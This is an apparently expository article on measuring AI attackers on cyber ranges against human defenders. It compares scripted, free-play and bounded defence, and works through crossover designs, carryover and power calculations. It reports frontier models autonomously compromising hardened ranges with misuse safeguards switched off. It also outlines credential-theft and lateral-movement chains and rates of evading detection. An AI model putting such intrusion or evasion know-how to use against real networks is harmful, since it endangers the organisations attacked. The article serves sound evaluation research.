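# Human defenders under fixed limits in tests of AI attackers

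## Why tests of AI attackers need defenders, and why defenders make them hard to compare

A cyber range is an isolated simulated network for testing and practising attack and defence. Companies and armed forces use ranges to train people, and more recently governments and AI developers have used them to test how well AI models can hack. In these tests, an AI attacker (an AI model with its tools and instructions) runs as an agent, which means it issues commands, reads the output and decides what to try next, usually with no human help.

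The organisers first fix the attacker's starting access and objective. The attacker may start with a machine on the network and no passwords, or with an ordinary employee's account, as though somebody had already clicked on a malicious link. The objective may be a particular file or control of the server that manages everybody's accounts. To reach it, the attacker must complete a chain of steps, such as scanning for machines, finding one with a weakness, stealing a password from it and using the password to log in to a more useful machine. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has a range of this kind called "The Last Ones". According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, the range has 32 steps across about 20 machines and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours to complete.

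On a defended network, monitoring software looks for odd events, such as one account logging in to forty machines in a minute, and raises an alert. The alert doesn't stop the intruder, so a person or program has to decide whether it matters and, if so, contain the intruder by isolating a machine or disabling an account so that the intrusion cannot spread. In a large organisation, a security operations centre (SOC) does this.

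The simplest score is whether the attacker reached the objective. For The Last Ones, AISI also averages the number of steps completed over ten runs and plots it against the number of tokens (short chunks of text) the model has processed, with a cap of 100 million tokens per run. If defenders are present, the organisers can also record when the defenders noticed the attacker and how far it had got before they contained it.

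### Ranges with nobody watching

The leading tests lack most of the defences described above. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) listed poor representation of defensive monitoring among the faults of capture-the-flag challenges, the self-contained hacking puzzles that AISI had started from. It described ranges with defensive tools as the remedy. Well over a year later, AISI wrote that its ranges still lacked active defenders, defensive tooling and any penalty for setting off alerts.

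Zero Energy, the range whose results AISI published on 1 December 2026, closed part of the gap. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (2026) says the network imitates that of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research, with stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists some of the protections: separate account systems for the corporate, management and research parts of the network, a dedicated workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and endpoint protection, which is software on each machine that blocks suspicious activity. The AI attackers started on a machine with network access but no credentials for the company's domains. They had to recover the stored, scrambled password of the research domain's built-in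 administrator, which would give them control of that domain's Windows systems.

AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the range. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 of its runs, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 that finished, as Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run overall took 5 hours and 18 minutes. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every attempt.

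The result comes with caveats. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse, and a mistake in the router's configuration let the attackers reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. The most important caveat here is that the network had no SOC and no incident response, human or AI, although its endpoint protection ran automatically.

The models worked unwatched for fifteen hours, nearly two working shifts, forming hypotheses about the hardened services and running experiments on them. This sort of activity can set off alerts, so a competent team might have caught the models in the first hour. But if they had known that somebody was watching, they might have worked more quietly and got through anyway. The Zero Energy result is consistent with both possibilities.

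Some evidence suggests that breaking in and staying hidden are separate skills. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular reports average success rates on simulated network attacks of 100% for GPT-6 Astra and 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On evasion tasks, the two were nearly level, at 52% and 51%. One of these models solved Zero Energy in every finished run, and the other never did. The gap between them might be smaller on a monitored network, but no one can tell from a range where being noticed has no consequences.

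### The case for adding people, and the catch

In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) also recommended adding active defenders who can detect and counter an attack. They gave Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a set of capture-the-flag challenges that people had struggled with in earlier RAND work. Those people almost never solved the harder challenges, even with eight hours and the AI chatbots of August 2025 to help them. Claude Code solved each challenge in under an hour, and the whole set cost less than $20. A test can't distinguish between strong models once they all get full marks, and the RAND team expected this to happen with ranges of passive, vulnerable machines too.

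They warned that tests with defenders are much more complex and expensive to build, and that the results depend on how good the defenders are. The second problem is harder to solve, because a tester with enough money can cover the expense but can't make two teams of defenders identical.

An advisory from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) shows how much defenders can differ. In August 2026 CISA reported on two simulated attacks that its red team, the staff who play the intruder, had carried out at the same time on two organisations that had requested them. The methods were nearly identical, according to WaterISAC's *CISA’s Red Team Advisory Puts a Water Utility Under the Microscope* (2026). The water utility's SOC isolated machines within minutes. The red team had to fall back on an assumed breach, in which the intruder is given a foothold inside the network, and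 even then the SOC intercepted part of the attack, according to Executive Gov. The other organisation, in the government sector, had security alerts but failed to act on them, as Starks (2026) reported in *Water sector passes, government sector fails*. It found out about the intrusion when CISA told it afterwards, according to Paganini (2026) in *CISA Red Team Fully Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs*.

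The red team eventually took full control of both networks, so a yes-or-no score would rate the two attacks equally. A score based on the time to first containment would make much the same attack look clumsy on one network and stealthy on the other. The SOCs don't explain all of that difference, because the networks differed too. A range can give every team an identical copy of the network to defend, but the teams themselves will still differ.

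One way around the problem is to replace human defenders with AI agents. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) proposes agents that monitor the network, harden it and respond while the attacker works, so that researchers can compare the same attacker with and without opposition. These agents can adapt, and a tester can run them as often as the budget allows. Still, results against them are only indirect evidence of how an attacker would fare against human staff. And if a tester upgrades the defending model whenever a better one comes out, scores from different years will not be comparable.

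### One attack, told twice

Suppose an AI attacker starts with the password of an employee in a company's accounts department and is trying to reach the payroll database. At 10:00 it logs in to the employee's workstation. At 10:20 it finds the password for the backup software's account in a forgotten file. At 10:30 it uses that account to log in to a file server. This triggers an alert because the account has never logged in from a workstation before.

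Now suppose the defence is scripted, so that the defender, whether a person or a program, responds to each foreseen event in a way the organisers fixed beforehand. For this alert, the scripted response is to wait ten minutes and then isolate the workstation, which happens at 10:40. By then the attacker has opened a separate connection through the file server, which the script doesn't cover, and at 11:30 it reaches the payroll database. Any other AI attacker that takes the same route will meet the same response at the same minute. If one attacker succeeds and another fails, the difference is not due to the defenders having a good or bad day. But an attacker that gets off the workstation within ten minutes will beat this defence every time, and no defender will notice the pattern.

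Suppose the same attack is run again under free play, where defenders may do anything the general rules of the exercise allow. The analyst on duty sees the alert and remembers that backups run at night. She disables the backup account, searches the logs for other places where it has been active, finds the file server and isolates it. Then she guesses where the intruder is heading and changes the password on the payroll database. By 10:50 the attack is over. Her guess came from her reading of this particular intruder, not from a script, and that kind of judgment is the reason for having a person there.

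The next day, a second AI attacker takes the same steps in the same order against a different team. That team's analyst is busy with a false alarm, assumes that a colleague is doing maintenance, and closes the alert. The attacker has the payroll data by 11:15. The second attacker therefore scores higher than the first, even though both did the same things.

Scripted defence has high repeatability, meaning that the same attacker gets much the same result each time it meets comparable defenders. But it has low adaptivity, which is the defenders' capacity to change what they do in response to a particular attacker. Free play has high adaptivity and low repeatability. A tester who wants to determine both which of two models is more dangerous and how a model would fare against people needs some of each property.

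### Lanes, free play and the Prussian war game

Armed forces have faced the same tension for much longer, and the term "free play" comes from their exercises. *Free Play Training* (Brusch and Hotvet, 2012) contrasts it with what the US Marine Corps calls lane training, in which a unit meets prepared events, such as a sniper or a roadside bomb, and evaluators check whether it responds correctly. The opposing side answers to a central coordinator who knows what the unit is planning and where the scenario should go. Brusch and Hotvet, both Marine captains, objected that a unit trained this way never meets an enemy who is thinking for himself. Their alternative was a seven-day exercise at the Marines' school for new officers, in which two halves of a student company fought each other with broad, opposing tasks and no scheduled events.

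They wanted to keep the lanes, which they thought were the most effective way to rehearse and evaluate specific skills, but they conceded that a checklist could not capture the value of free play. That position works for a trainer, who wants lieutenants to develop better judgement and does not need to rank one week's enemy against another's, but a tester of AI attackers has to rank the attackers.

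The argument goes back further, to Kriegsspiel, the war game that the Prussian army took up in 1824. Two teams wrote orders to their troops and handed them to an umpire, who moved the pieces on a map and used dice and tables to decide the outcome of the fighting. The rules grew over the decades, and many players began to use and abuse them to win, at the expense of tactical realism, according to the Naval Postgraduate School's *Distant History (including First Generation war games)*. In 1876 Julius von Verdy du Vernois, a Prussian officer, published a short book, now in the Hoover Institution's wargaming collection, that argued for dropping the charts and tables and letting umpires use their own expertise to decide outcomes. His version became known as free Kriegsspiel and the older one as rigid Kriegsspiel.

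The parallel with cyber ranges is looser than it looks, because Verdy freed the umpire, and the players had always been free. Even under the rigid rules, a commander could send his cavalry wherever he liked. But in one turn, which represented two minutes, a squadron could cover only 400 paces of open ground or 250 of light forest, whoever commanded it. Rigid Kriegsspiel therefore had players who made their own decisions within limits that were the same for everybody, and neither version of the payroll attack has such a player.

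### Bounded free play

The same arrangement on a cyber range is bounded free play, in which defenders choose freely within limits that the organisers set beforehand and keep the same for every attacker. There are four kinds of limit, and the analyst in the payroll example could face any of them.

Limits on time set how soon, how late or for how long a defender may act. She might have to wait ten minutes after an alert before touching anything. Limits on tools restrict what she can use. She might be able to disable accounts and isolate machines, but not install her own monitoring software. Under staged authority, she gets stronger powers only after a set time, a set finding or an approval. She might need proof of an intrusion before she may cut off a file server that half the company depends on. Scheduled events happen to her at fixed moments, whatever the attacker does. For example, a manager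 might ring at 10:25 in every session (one run of one attacker against one team) to complain that the email is down. Exercise organisers call such an event an inject, and the control team, which referees the session, releases it.

In all these cases she still decides what the alert means and where the intruder is probably going. The organisers have removed some of the ways two teams could differ for reasons unrelated to the attacker.

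Fixed limits may also remove the benefit of human judgement. Schechter (2020), in *Wargaming Cyber Security*, writing as a game designer at the US Naval War College, observed that small, focused cyber wargames can make decisions more manageable by restricting technologies and behaviours. He also warned that badly simplified networks can artificially limit players' creativity. He was discussing games about human decisions, which he distinguished from hands-on technical exercises, but both points also apply to a cyber range. If the analyst has to wait too long or can do too little, she can't make use of her good guess about the payroll database, and the organisers might as well have used a scripted defender.

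The question is whether limits on time, tools, authority and events can make results for different AI attackers comparable while leaving defenders free enough to adapt. Nobody appears to have published the experiment that would answer it directly, in which the same AI attackers face scripted, limited and free human defenders in turn. The existing evidence comes from experiments on related problems and from how people run exercises in practice, and much of the argument has to rest on reasoning alone.

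## Repeatability: what must stay the same when two AI attackers are compared

A test can be repeatable in some ways but not in others. A tester who insists on the wrong kind of repeatability will restrict the defenders more than the comparison requires.

### Four kinds of agreement

Suppose the organisers score the payroll attack from 0 to 100 by how far the attacker gets before the defenders stop it. They run two AI attackers, A and B, against several teams.

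The strictest standard of repeatability would require identical events, with the same commands, alerts and responses at the same minutes. A looser standard requires only similar scores, so an attacker that scores 60 against one team scores about 60 against the next. The difference between the attackers can also stay the same while their scores change. If A and B score 70 and 60 against a weak team, and 40 and 30 against a strong one, A is ahead by 10 both times. If they score 55 and 52 against a third team, A's lead shrinks to 3 but the ranking stays the same.

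Repeated runs cannot be made to produce identical events, even with no people involved. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) describes a set of ranges that return to the same starting state before every run, and AI attackers still performed inconsistently across repeated runs. With human defenders, identical events would be a bad sign, because a defender who responds to the attacker has to act differently when the attacker does.

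A claim about one attacker on its own, such as "it reaches the payroll database in six attempts out of ten against a competent SOC", depends on the attacker scoring similarly against different defending teams. A comparison of two attackers doesn't require the teams to be equally good. The tester needs a ranking that is stable across teams to find out which model is more dangerous, and a stable difference in scores to say by how much.

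Research on AI benchmarks supports separating these goals. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, analysed about 30,000 runs of AI agents on 22 benchmarks. Each agent consisted of a model and a scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools and turns its output into actions. They measured how reliably each benchmark ranked the agents, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Reliability was between 0.935 and 0.994 for fixed combinations of model and scaffold, but between 0.148 and 0.841 for the models alone, whatever scaffold they might run in. The same data could therefore rank the combinations reliably without ranking the models reliably.

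A tester comparing AI attackers can ignore a task's difficulty if every agent takes the task and it is equally hard for all of them, because it then lowers all the scores without changing the ranking. A task that suits one agent better than another can change the ranking. Defending teams affect AI attackers in both ways, so it helps to split a score into parts that show each effect separately.

### What goes into a score

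The score from one session is a sum:

*score = average + attacker + team + attacker-by-team interaction + session order + remaining noise*

The average is the mean score over all the attackers and teams in the test, say 50. The attacker term is how far above or below the average a particular attacker tends to score. If it is +5 for A and −5 for B, the true difference is 10 points, which is what the tester wants to measure. The team term is how much a team raises or lowers every attacker's score, so a strong team might lower each score by 15 points.

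The interaction is the part of a result that comes from a team doing unusually well or badly against one particular attacker. An analyst who used to look after backups may quickly spot an attacker that steals the backup account, but be no better than anyone else against one that goes through the email server. A single number for her team's strength cannot show that the team is strong against the first attacker and ordinary against the second.

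A Swedish study shows how much the gap between two attackers can depend on who is defending. Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues (2026), in *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents*, ran an automated attack tool called Lore for two hours at a time on a network of 37 virtual machines. Its "Guided" setting attacked only machines on the fastest route to a payroll server, while its "Exploratory" setting ranged more widely. The researchers added penalty points for each machine for as long as Lore controlled it. With simulated office workers on the network and nobody defending it, Exploratory scored about 10,900 points, nearly four times Guided's 2,900. Against human defenders the order reversed, and Exploratory averaged about 1,800 points to Guided's 2,100.

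The reversal means little because only five people took part, three against Guided and two against Exploratory. Attack costs for the three who faced Guided ranged from 1,568 to 2,462, a spread well over twice the gap between the two settings' averages. Nobody faced both settings, so it is unclear whether Exploratory was slightly worse against people or faced better defenders. The sharp narrowing of the gap is harder to attribute to chance, because people could shut down or disconnect machines before Lore had roamed far, and roaming was Exploratory's main way of raising the attack cost.

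Session order can affect results because defenders start their second session already knowing the network and the tools, and they may also be tired. People also adjust to results quickly. In *Bounded Reasoning*, Aref, Wei and Mandayam (2026) had 80 online workers from software and IT services play 40 rounds of a simple defence game against a learning attacker, choosing one of six points to protect each time. Players were more likely to protect the same point again after a success than after a failure. Automated defenders were slightly ahead of the people in rounds 11 to 20, but the people were slightly ahead in the last 20. The attacker was also changing, from mostly random moves to mostly deliberate ones, so the result doesn't isolate human learning. It does show that an average over a whole series can hide a change in which defenders are ahead.

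The remaining noise is everything else, such as whether the analyst is getting coffee when the alert comes in, or whether the attacker happens to open the right forgotten file first. Some of this noise comes from the defenders, but a good deal may come from the AI. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) asked coding agents to improve a program that predicts flight delays. They ran six pairings of agent and model 52 times each, under fixed settings and with no opponent. The typical spread between identical runs of one pairing was larger than the spread between the six pairings' averages. If someone had compared two pairings on three runs each, the weaker one would have come out ahead between 28% and 44% of the time.

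### Letting every team face both attackers

If attackers A and B face different defending teams, the difference between their scores includes the difference between the teams. If they face the same team, the team term and the average cancel when one score is subtracted from the other, because each adds the same amount to both scores. The result is the true difference between the attackers plus any effects of attacker-team interaction, session order and noise.

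Medical researchers use this arrangement in crossover trials, where each patient receives two treatments in turn. Li, Yu and colleagues (2015), in *Design, Analysis, and Reporting of Crossover Trials for Inclusion in a Meta-Analysis*, explain that a crossover trial can be as precise as a trial with separate groups while using half as many people, because each person supplies two measurements. It often needs even fewer, because one person's results usually vary less than results from different people. In their made-up example, ten patients are enough to estimate the difference between two treatments as 8.7, with a 95% confidence interval from 7.2 to 10.2.

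Giving each patient both treatments reduces the margin of error only if the analyst works with each patient's own difference between the two. Li and colleagues found that 60 of 83 crossover trials of glaucoma treatments presented their results as though the treatments had gone to separate groups. Testers would make the same mistake if they reported attacker A's average over all teams next to attacker B's, each with its own margin of error, because those margins include the differences between teams that a paired test can remove.

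#### What learning does to the comparison

What defenders learn in their first session can distort the measured difference between two attackers. Suppose attacker A's true score is 60 and B's is 50, and every team's experience from the first session lowers the second attacker's score by 8 points. If every team faces A first, A scores 60 and B scores 42, so the measured difference is 18 points instead of 10.

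The remedy is to randomise the order, so that half the teams meet A first and half meet B first. The A-first teams still show a difference of 18. Against the B-first teams, B scores 50 and A scores 52, a difference of 2. The average of 18 and 2 is 10, which is the correct difference.

Averaging the results from both orders works only if defenders learn equally much from each attacker. Suppose A scores 60 and B scores 50 against teams that have met neither. B is noisy and leaves a long trail of alerts, so meeting it first lowers A's score by 12 points. A is quiet, and meeting it first lowers B's score by only 2. With the A-first teams, A scores 60 and B scores 48, a difference of 12. With the B-first teams, A scores 48 and B scores 50, a difference of −2. The average difference is 5, half of A's actual lead of 10, and running more teams would not correct the error.

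Medical researchers call this carryover. In drug trials, they deal with it by using a "washout" period, which lets the first treatment leave the body before the second one starts. *Essential statistical principles of clinical trials of pain treatments* recommends crossover trials only where the effect fades fairly soon after the treatment stops. Li and colleagues give a vaccine as an example of an unsuitable treatment, because it changes the patient permanently. Experience of an AI attacker is closer to the vaccine, because an analyst who has watched an intruder search old files for passwords will still remember it after a two-week break.

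Li and colleagues warn that testing for carryover afterwards, and keeping only the first sessions if it shows up, leads to biased estimates. It is better to prevent as much of the learning as possible, and there are two main ways to do this.

One way to reduce the effect of learning is to let the defenders practise before the scored sessions. Di Tizio, Massacci and colleagues (2020), in *An Experimental Approach for Estimating Cyber Risk*, proposed a way to run attack-and-defence exercises as controlled experiments, with a training phase before the trials so that learning would not bias them. People usually improve most in their first few attempts, so a couple of unscored practice sessions could remove much of the difference between the first scored session and the second. The practice attacker should be neither A nor B, because defenders would otherwise learn the habits of one of them in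 advance.

Testers can also change the network between sessions, because a defender who meets the same network twice already knows, the second time, where to find a forgotten password file. Hitaj, Denker and colleagues (2025), in *A Case Study on the Use of Representativeness Bias as a Defense*, had the same problem when testing human hackers. They wanted each hacker to attempt a challenge with and without a planted distraction, a log in which half the entries pointed to a web page with no weakness. Because a hacker who had already solved a challenge would approach it differently the second time, they built two challenges that looked different but needed the same techniques. One group got the distraction in the first challenge, and the other group got it in the second.

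On a cyber range, this would mean two networks, X and Y, with different names, layouts and hiding places but the same kinds of weakness. The organisers would divide the teams at random among four schedules:

- A on X, then B on Y
- A on Y, then B on X
- B on X, then A on Y
- B on Y, then A on X

If Y is harder than X, the difference affects both attackers equally and cancels in the average. But designing two networks to match doesn't guarantee that they will behave alike. In the study by Hitaj and colleagues, the distraction significantly diverted hackers in only one of the two challenges. A network that happens to suit A would still favour A under all four schedules. Using more networks would reduce the effect of such accidents. *Automated Generation of Cybersecurity Exercise Scenarios* (2026) describes software that generates networks, which could make this practical.

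With more than two attackers, the organisers can use a Latin square, a set of orders in which every attacker appears equally often in each position. *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (2026) reports a Latin-square experiment in which 24 people, half of them security analysts, each sorted 16 alerts using four kinds of on-screen explanation. But a session against an AI attacker can last a whole working day, so a team that faces four attackers may well lose a member before the end. A missing session does more harm in a paired design, because its paired session can no longer be used for that comparison.

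Even on a new network, the defenders still remember how the attacker behaved in earlier sessions. The organisers can avoid this problem with the AI attackers by starting each session with a copy that has no memory of the previous ones.

### How many teams a comparison needs

The terms of the score also determine how large a test must be. Statisticians measure the spread of each term by its variance, the square of the standard deviation. Suppose the standard deviations are 15 points for teams, 10 for the interaction and 15 for the remaining noise, which gives variances of 225, 100 and 225, and suppose the true difference between A and B is 10 points. These numbers are invented for illustration. Nobody seems to have published real ones for human defenders facing AI attackers, and measuring them would take an experiment like the one proposed near the end of this reference.

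The usual target is 80% power at the 5% level. This means that if the difference is real, the test has an 80% chance of detecting it, and if there is no difference at all, the test has a 5% chance of reporting one anyway. The approximate formula is:

*number needed = 7.85 × variance of the difference ÷ (true difference)²*

The 7.85 comes from the chosen power and level. It is (1.96 + 0.84)².

If each attacker faces separate teams, each score has a variance of 225 + 100 + 225 = 550. The difference between two such scores has twice that variance, 1,100, because the variances of independent scores add even when the scores are subtracted. The formula gives 7.85 × 1,100 ÷ 100, or about 86.3, so the tester needs 87 teams per attacker, or 174 altogether.

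If every team faces both attackers, the team variance of 225 cancels out. Each score now contributes 100 + 225 = 325, and the difference has a variance of 650. The formula gives just over 51, so the tester needs 52 teams. This assumes the order of sessions is balanced and carryover is negligible.

If limits on the defenders halve both the interaction and the noise, the variance of the difference falls to 325, and 26 teams are enough. But the limits might also halve the true difference, from 10 points to 5. The formula divides by the square of the difference, so the number of teams needed would quadruple, to 103.

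| Design | Variance of the difference | True difference | Teams needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate teams, free play | 1,100 | 10 | 87 per attacker |
| Every team faces both, free play | 650 | 10 | 52 |
| Every team faces both, limits halve interaction and noise | 325 | 10 | 26 |
| Every team faces both, limits also halve the difference | 325 | 5 | 103 |

An exact calculation would add a team or two to each row. Even 52 teams, at two sessions each, would need 104 sessions, and the Swedish study had only five operators. The experiment by Aref and colleagues, with 40 people in each of two conditions, had 80% power only for differences of at least 0.63 standard deviations, while the difference between A and B in the example with separate teams is about 0.43.

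Testing a single team once against each attacker would be an unreliable way to compare them. Under free play, the team's results would put B ahead of A about 35% of the time if scores are normally distributed, which is well inside the range that Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka found for their coding agents. Any test that picks a winner using one team has roughly this problem, unless one attacker is much better than the other.

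A tester could recruit fewer teams and use each of them more often. If every team faced each attacker twice, the tester would need 34 teams instead of 52, but 136 sessions instead of 104, and every extra session would give the defenders another chance to learn. Repeated sessions average out the noise but not the interaction, which is fixed for each team, so the tester would need 16 teams even with unlimited sessions per team. Hardy and colleagues found a similar limit in benchmarks, where an infinite number of extra tasks would have raised the reliability of model rankings by at most 0.097 because the benchmarks covered too few scaffolds.

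### When a limit is worth having

The last two rows of the table differ only in how the limits affect the true difference. One case needs more than the 52 teams required without limits, and the other needs fewer. The threshold between them is easy to derive.

Call the variance of the paired difference *V* and the true difference *d*. Without limits, the tester needs 7.85 × *V* ÷ *d*² teams. Suppose a limit keeps a share *v* of the variance and a share *k* of the difference. The new requirement is 7.85 × *vV* ÷ (*kd*)², which is the old requirement multiplied by *v* ÷ *k*². This is a saving only if *v* is smaller than *k*², or in other words:

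*k > √v*

A limit therefore helps only if the share of the difference it keeps is greater than the square root of the share of the variance it keeps. If it halves the variance, it must keep more than 71% of the difference, so A's 10-point lead must not shrink to 7. If it removes three quarters of the variance, it can lose almost half of the difference and still help. A mild limit that removes only a fifth of the variance must keep more than 89% of the difference, so it could easily do more harm than good without anyone noticing.

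Research on AI agents shows that comparing them takes more runs when the gap between them is smaller, and fewer when their results vary less. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026) studies methods for automatically improving agents. On a set of command-line tasks, it reports that detecting a gap of 6.6 percentage points takes 6 runs per method, while a gap of 3.4 takes 23 and a gap of 1.2 takes 181. In the experiments in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), detecting a one-point improvement takes 36 runs per agent at the median spread in results, but only 8 at the lowest.

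A limit on the defenders can shrink a real difference between two attackers in many ways. An enforced wait before containment, for example, may give a slow attacker time to reach the same server as a fast one. In the extreme case, the defenders' script is so weak that both attackers reach the payroll database every time, so the variance and the measured difference are both zero, and running more sessions will not reveal a difference.

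The variance in this rule is only what remains after subtracting one attacker's results from the other's. If a limit made all teams equally strong overall but left the interaction and noise unchanged, it would cut the number of teams needed from 87 per attacker to 52 when each attacker faces separate teams, but would change nothing when every team already faces both. Organisers who want to use limits to make their teams more alike should first check whether pairing has already removed the effect of those differences.

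Limits on defenders also don't reduce the attacker's own randomness. If 125 of the 225 points of noise come from the AI, even a rule that made the defenders perfectly consistent would leave those 125 in place. Halving the noise, as in the example, might therefore take more than limits on defenders.

A limit can pass the test and still understate the difference between two attackers. Suppose it halves the variance but shrinks A's lead from 10 points under free play to 8. The tester then needs 40 teams instead of 52 for the same chance of finding that A is ahead. The understated lead matters little to someone who only wants a ranking, but a great deal to someone who wants to know how much more dangerous a new model is than the last one.

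### Checking the attack and the opposition

This arithmetic assumes that the attacker is working properly, which was not always true when Nyberg and colleagues tested automated defenders. Some of the defenders had learned by trial and error in a simulator, and one followed a simple hand-written rule. Before each session the researchers restored the network from a saved copy and let it settle for half an hour, and they drew the defenders in random order. Despite these precautions, the attacker, Lore, malfunctioned for a number of rounds, and the researchers credited the defenders when it made little progress.

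They discovered the fault only when they added a defender that did nothing and it performed very well. After that, they used the first interval of each day as a calibration run, in which Lore attacked with nobody defending. If Lore reached its goals, they knew that it worked and that any failures later in the day were related to the defence.

A broken attacker and an excellent defending team both produce a low score, so the score alone can't distinguish them. Random order and clean copies of the network don't help, since the same fault can recur in every session. One of the attacker's tools may fail, for instance, or the company that hosts the model may change something. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka point out that the software builds, load and routing behind a hosted model can change at any time, even when the user has fixed the model's name and the agent's version. If a tester runs A in March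 and B in June, a calibration run on each day of testing is the easiest way to avoid mistaking such a change for a difference between the models.

One undefended run will reveal only gross faults, because AI attackers vary so much anyway. It also doesn't test the defenders' equipment. In the Swedish study, the machine where Lore started was mistakenly left without the monitoring software that the others ran, so the defenders could neither see that machine nor act on it. Nobody noticed until the evaluation was over. Earlier, the command for cutting a machine off from the network had also stopped its alerts from reaching the defenders, and the simulated office workers had been turning machines back on after the defenders had shut them down. To catch faults like these, organisers could run a short, known attack before each session and check that the right alerts appear on the defenders' screens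 and that each containment command works as intended.

Di Tizio and colleagues proposed measuring a team's contribution by counting the successful attacks on the same network with and without the team. Undefended runs would also allow this comparison for AI attackers, which would help to separate a model that is good at breaking in from one that is good at coping with opposition. A and B might score the same on an undefended network but 10 points apart on a defended one, or the reverse.

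Even when all the equipment works, a comparison can still be flawed because people may not try equally hard against every opponent. Anthropic's *Claude is competitive with humans in (some) cyber competitions* (2025) describes a case with the roles reversed, where the AI defended and humans attacked. In February 2025, the company entered Claude in an eight-hour qualifying round of the Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, where student teams protect vulnerable networks from a human red team. Claude placed 10th out of 28, but Anthropic noted that it "was not targeted as aggressively as the human teams".

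The 10th place reflects both how well Claude defended and how gently the red team treated it, and the result doesn't show how much each contributed. Claude was also at a disadvantage because the researchers had accidentally given it an outdated tool for running commands. In the regional final the next month, it placed 6th out of 9, but the human teams had to defend some physical devices, such as security cameras, that Claude didn't, because the researchers couldn't reproduce the exact set-up. Running more sessions would average out random variation but not these differences. If a red team goes easier on the AI every time, its result will be as inflated after a hundred rounds as after one.

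Human defenders could try harder against some AI attackers than others. A team that knows it is facing the newest and most famous model might watch every alert, then relax against last year's model. The extra effort would lower the new model's score, just as a real weakness in the model would. The organisers can guard against this by assigning attackers at random and not telling the defenders which one they face. Defenders may still guess from the attacker's speed or style, so it would be worth asking them after each session which attacker they thought it was.

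## Adaptivity: what a human defender adds and how to tell whether it survives

The rule that *k* must exceed √*v* shows whether a limit makes two attackers easier to compare, but not how the limit affects the defenders. A limit could satisfy the rule and still leave twenty analysts all following the same script. A tester who wants human defenders for their judgement has to check separately that the limit still lets them use it.

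### Four parts of adaptivity

In the free-play version of the payroll attack, the analyst saw the backup account log in from a workstation and disabled it. If the intruder had stolen the email administrator's account instead, she would have disabled that one. This is responsiveness, meaning that the defender's response depends on what the attacker does.

She also isolated the file server as soon as she found it. An equally good analyst might have left it running for ten minutes to see where the intruder went next. Discretion is this freedom to choose between reasonable responses to the same evidence. The analyst on the other team made a mistake by assuming that a colleague was doing maintenance and closing the alert. A log of commands may not show which choices were discretion and which were mistakes.

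Defenders also learn. An analyst might notice at 11:00 that the intruder keeps searching old folders for passwords, and check those folders first for the rest of the session. Testers want to keep this kind of learning, as long as it doesn't carry over to the next attacker.

Finally, she changed the password on the payroll database, a step the writers of the scripted defence had not thought of. A script can include only actions its writers foresee, so unforeseen actions like this are the hardest part of adaptivity to reproduce without people.

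### A script with many branches

The script in the payroll example had one response to one alert. A longer script could isolate the file server if the intruder copies files from it, disable the backup account if the intruder uses it elsewhere, and so on for hundreds of situations. Would such a script be adaptive?

*On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (Kiely, Bowman and colleagues, 2023) analysed the entries to CAGE Challenge 2, a competition for automated defenders of a small simulated factory network. The defenders faced two active attackers that followed fixed rules. B-line started with information about the network and took the shortest route to the server that ran the factory's operations. Meander started without that information and tried to take over every machine in one part of the network before moving to the next.

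The entries that generally did best combined several neural networks, each trained against a different attacker, with a selector that identified the attacker and switched to the matching network. *Beyond CAGE* (2022) reports that the winner of the first CAGE challenge had the same structure, with one network for each of two attackers and a third to choose between them. *Learning Optimal Defender Strategies for CAGE-2 using a POMDP Model* (2025) reports that the highest-scoring method on the CAGE-2 leaderboard, CARDIFF, was still hierarchical.

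These defenders are very responsive. Nobody scripted their moves, and a trained network can surprise the people who trained it, but their options were settled before the attacker arrived. If an attacker behaved like neither B-line nor Meander, the selector could only pick the less unsuitable specialist. Kiely and colleagues noted that a network trained against one attacker does badly against others, while a network trained against all of them does worse against each than the specialist trained for it.

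More branches would help only up to a point. An attacker with four options at each of ten steps can take more than a million routes (4¹⁰ is 1,048,576). Designers can group similar routes, as the selector does, but they still have to foresee the groups. A branching script can therefore respond to as many situations as its designers are willing to write branches for, but it has no discretion and can't take actions they didn't foresee.

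### A person with one button

Suppose a human defender can only press a button that isolates a workstation. She has far fewer options than the automated defenders in CAGE Challenge 2, which could choose among 145 actions at every step, but she can still decide when to press the button.

Nochenson and Grossklags (2013), in *A Behavioral Investigation of the FlipIt Game*, tested people in almost this position. In FlipIt, two players compete for control of a board, which might represent a password-protected account. Players earn points while in control and can press a button at any time to take or keep control, for a small deduction in points. The 310 participants played 20-second rounds against a computer that pressed its button at regular intervals. The interval changed every round, ranging from one to five seconds, so participants couldn't reuse the rhythm that had worked in the previous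 round.

The best strategy was to press just after the computer did. One man beat the computer by at least 1,000 points in every round, even though its interval ranged from 1.61 to 3.64 seconds. One woman lost every round. On average, people improved, though some of that improvement probably came from getting used to the game rather than from learning how the opponent played.

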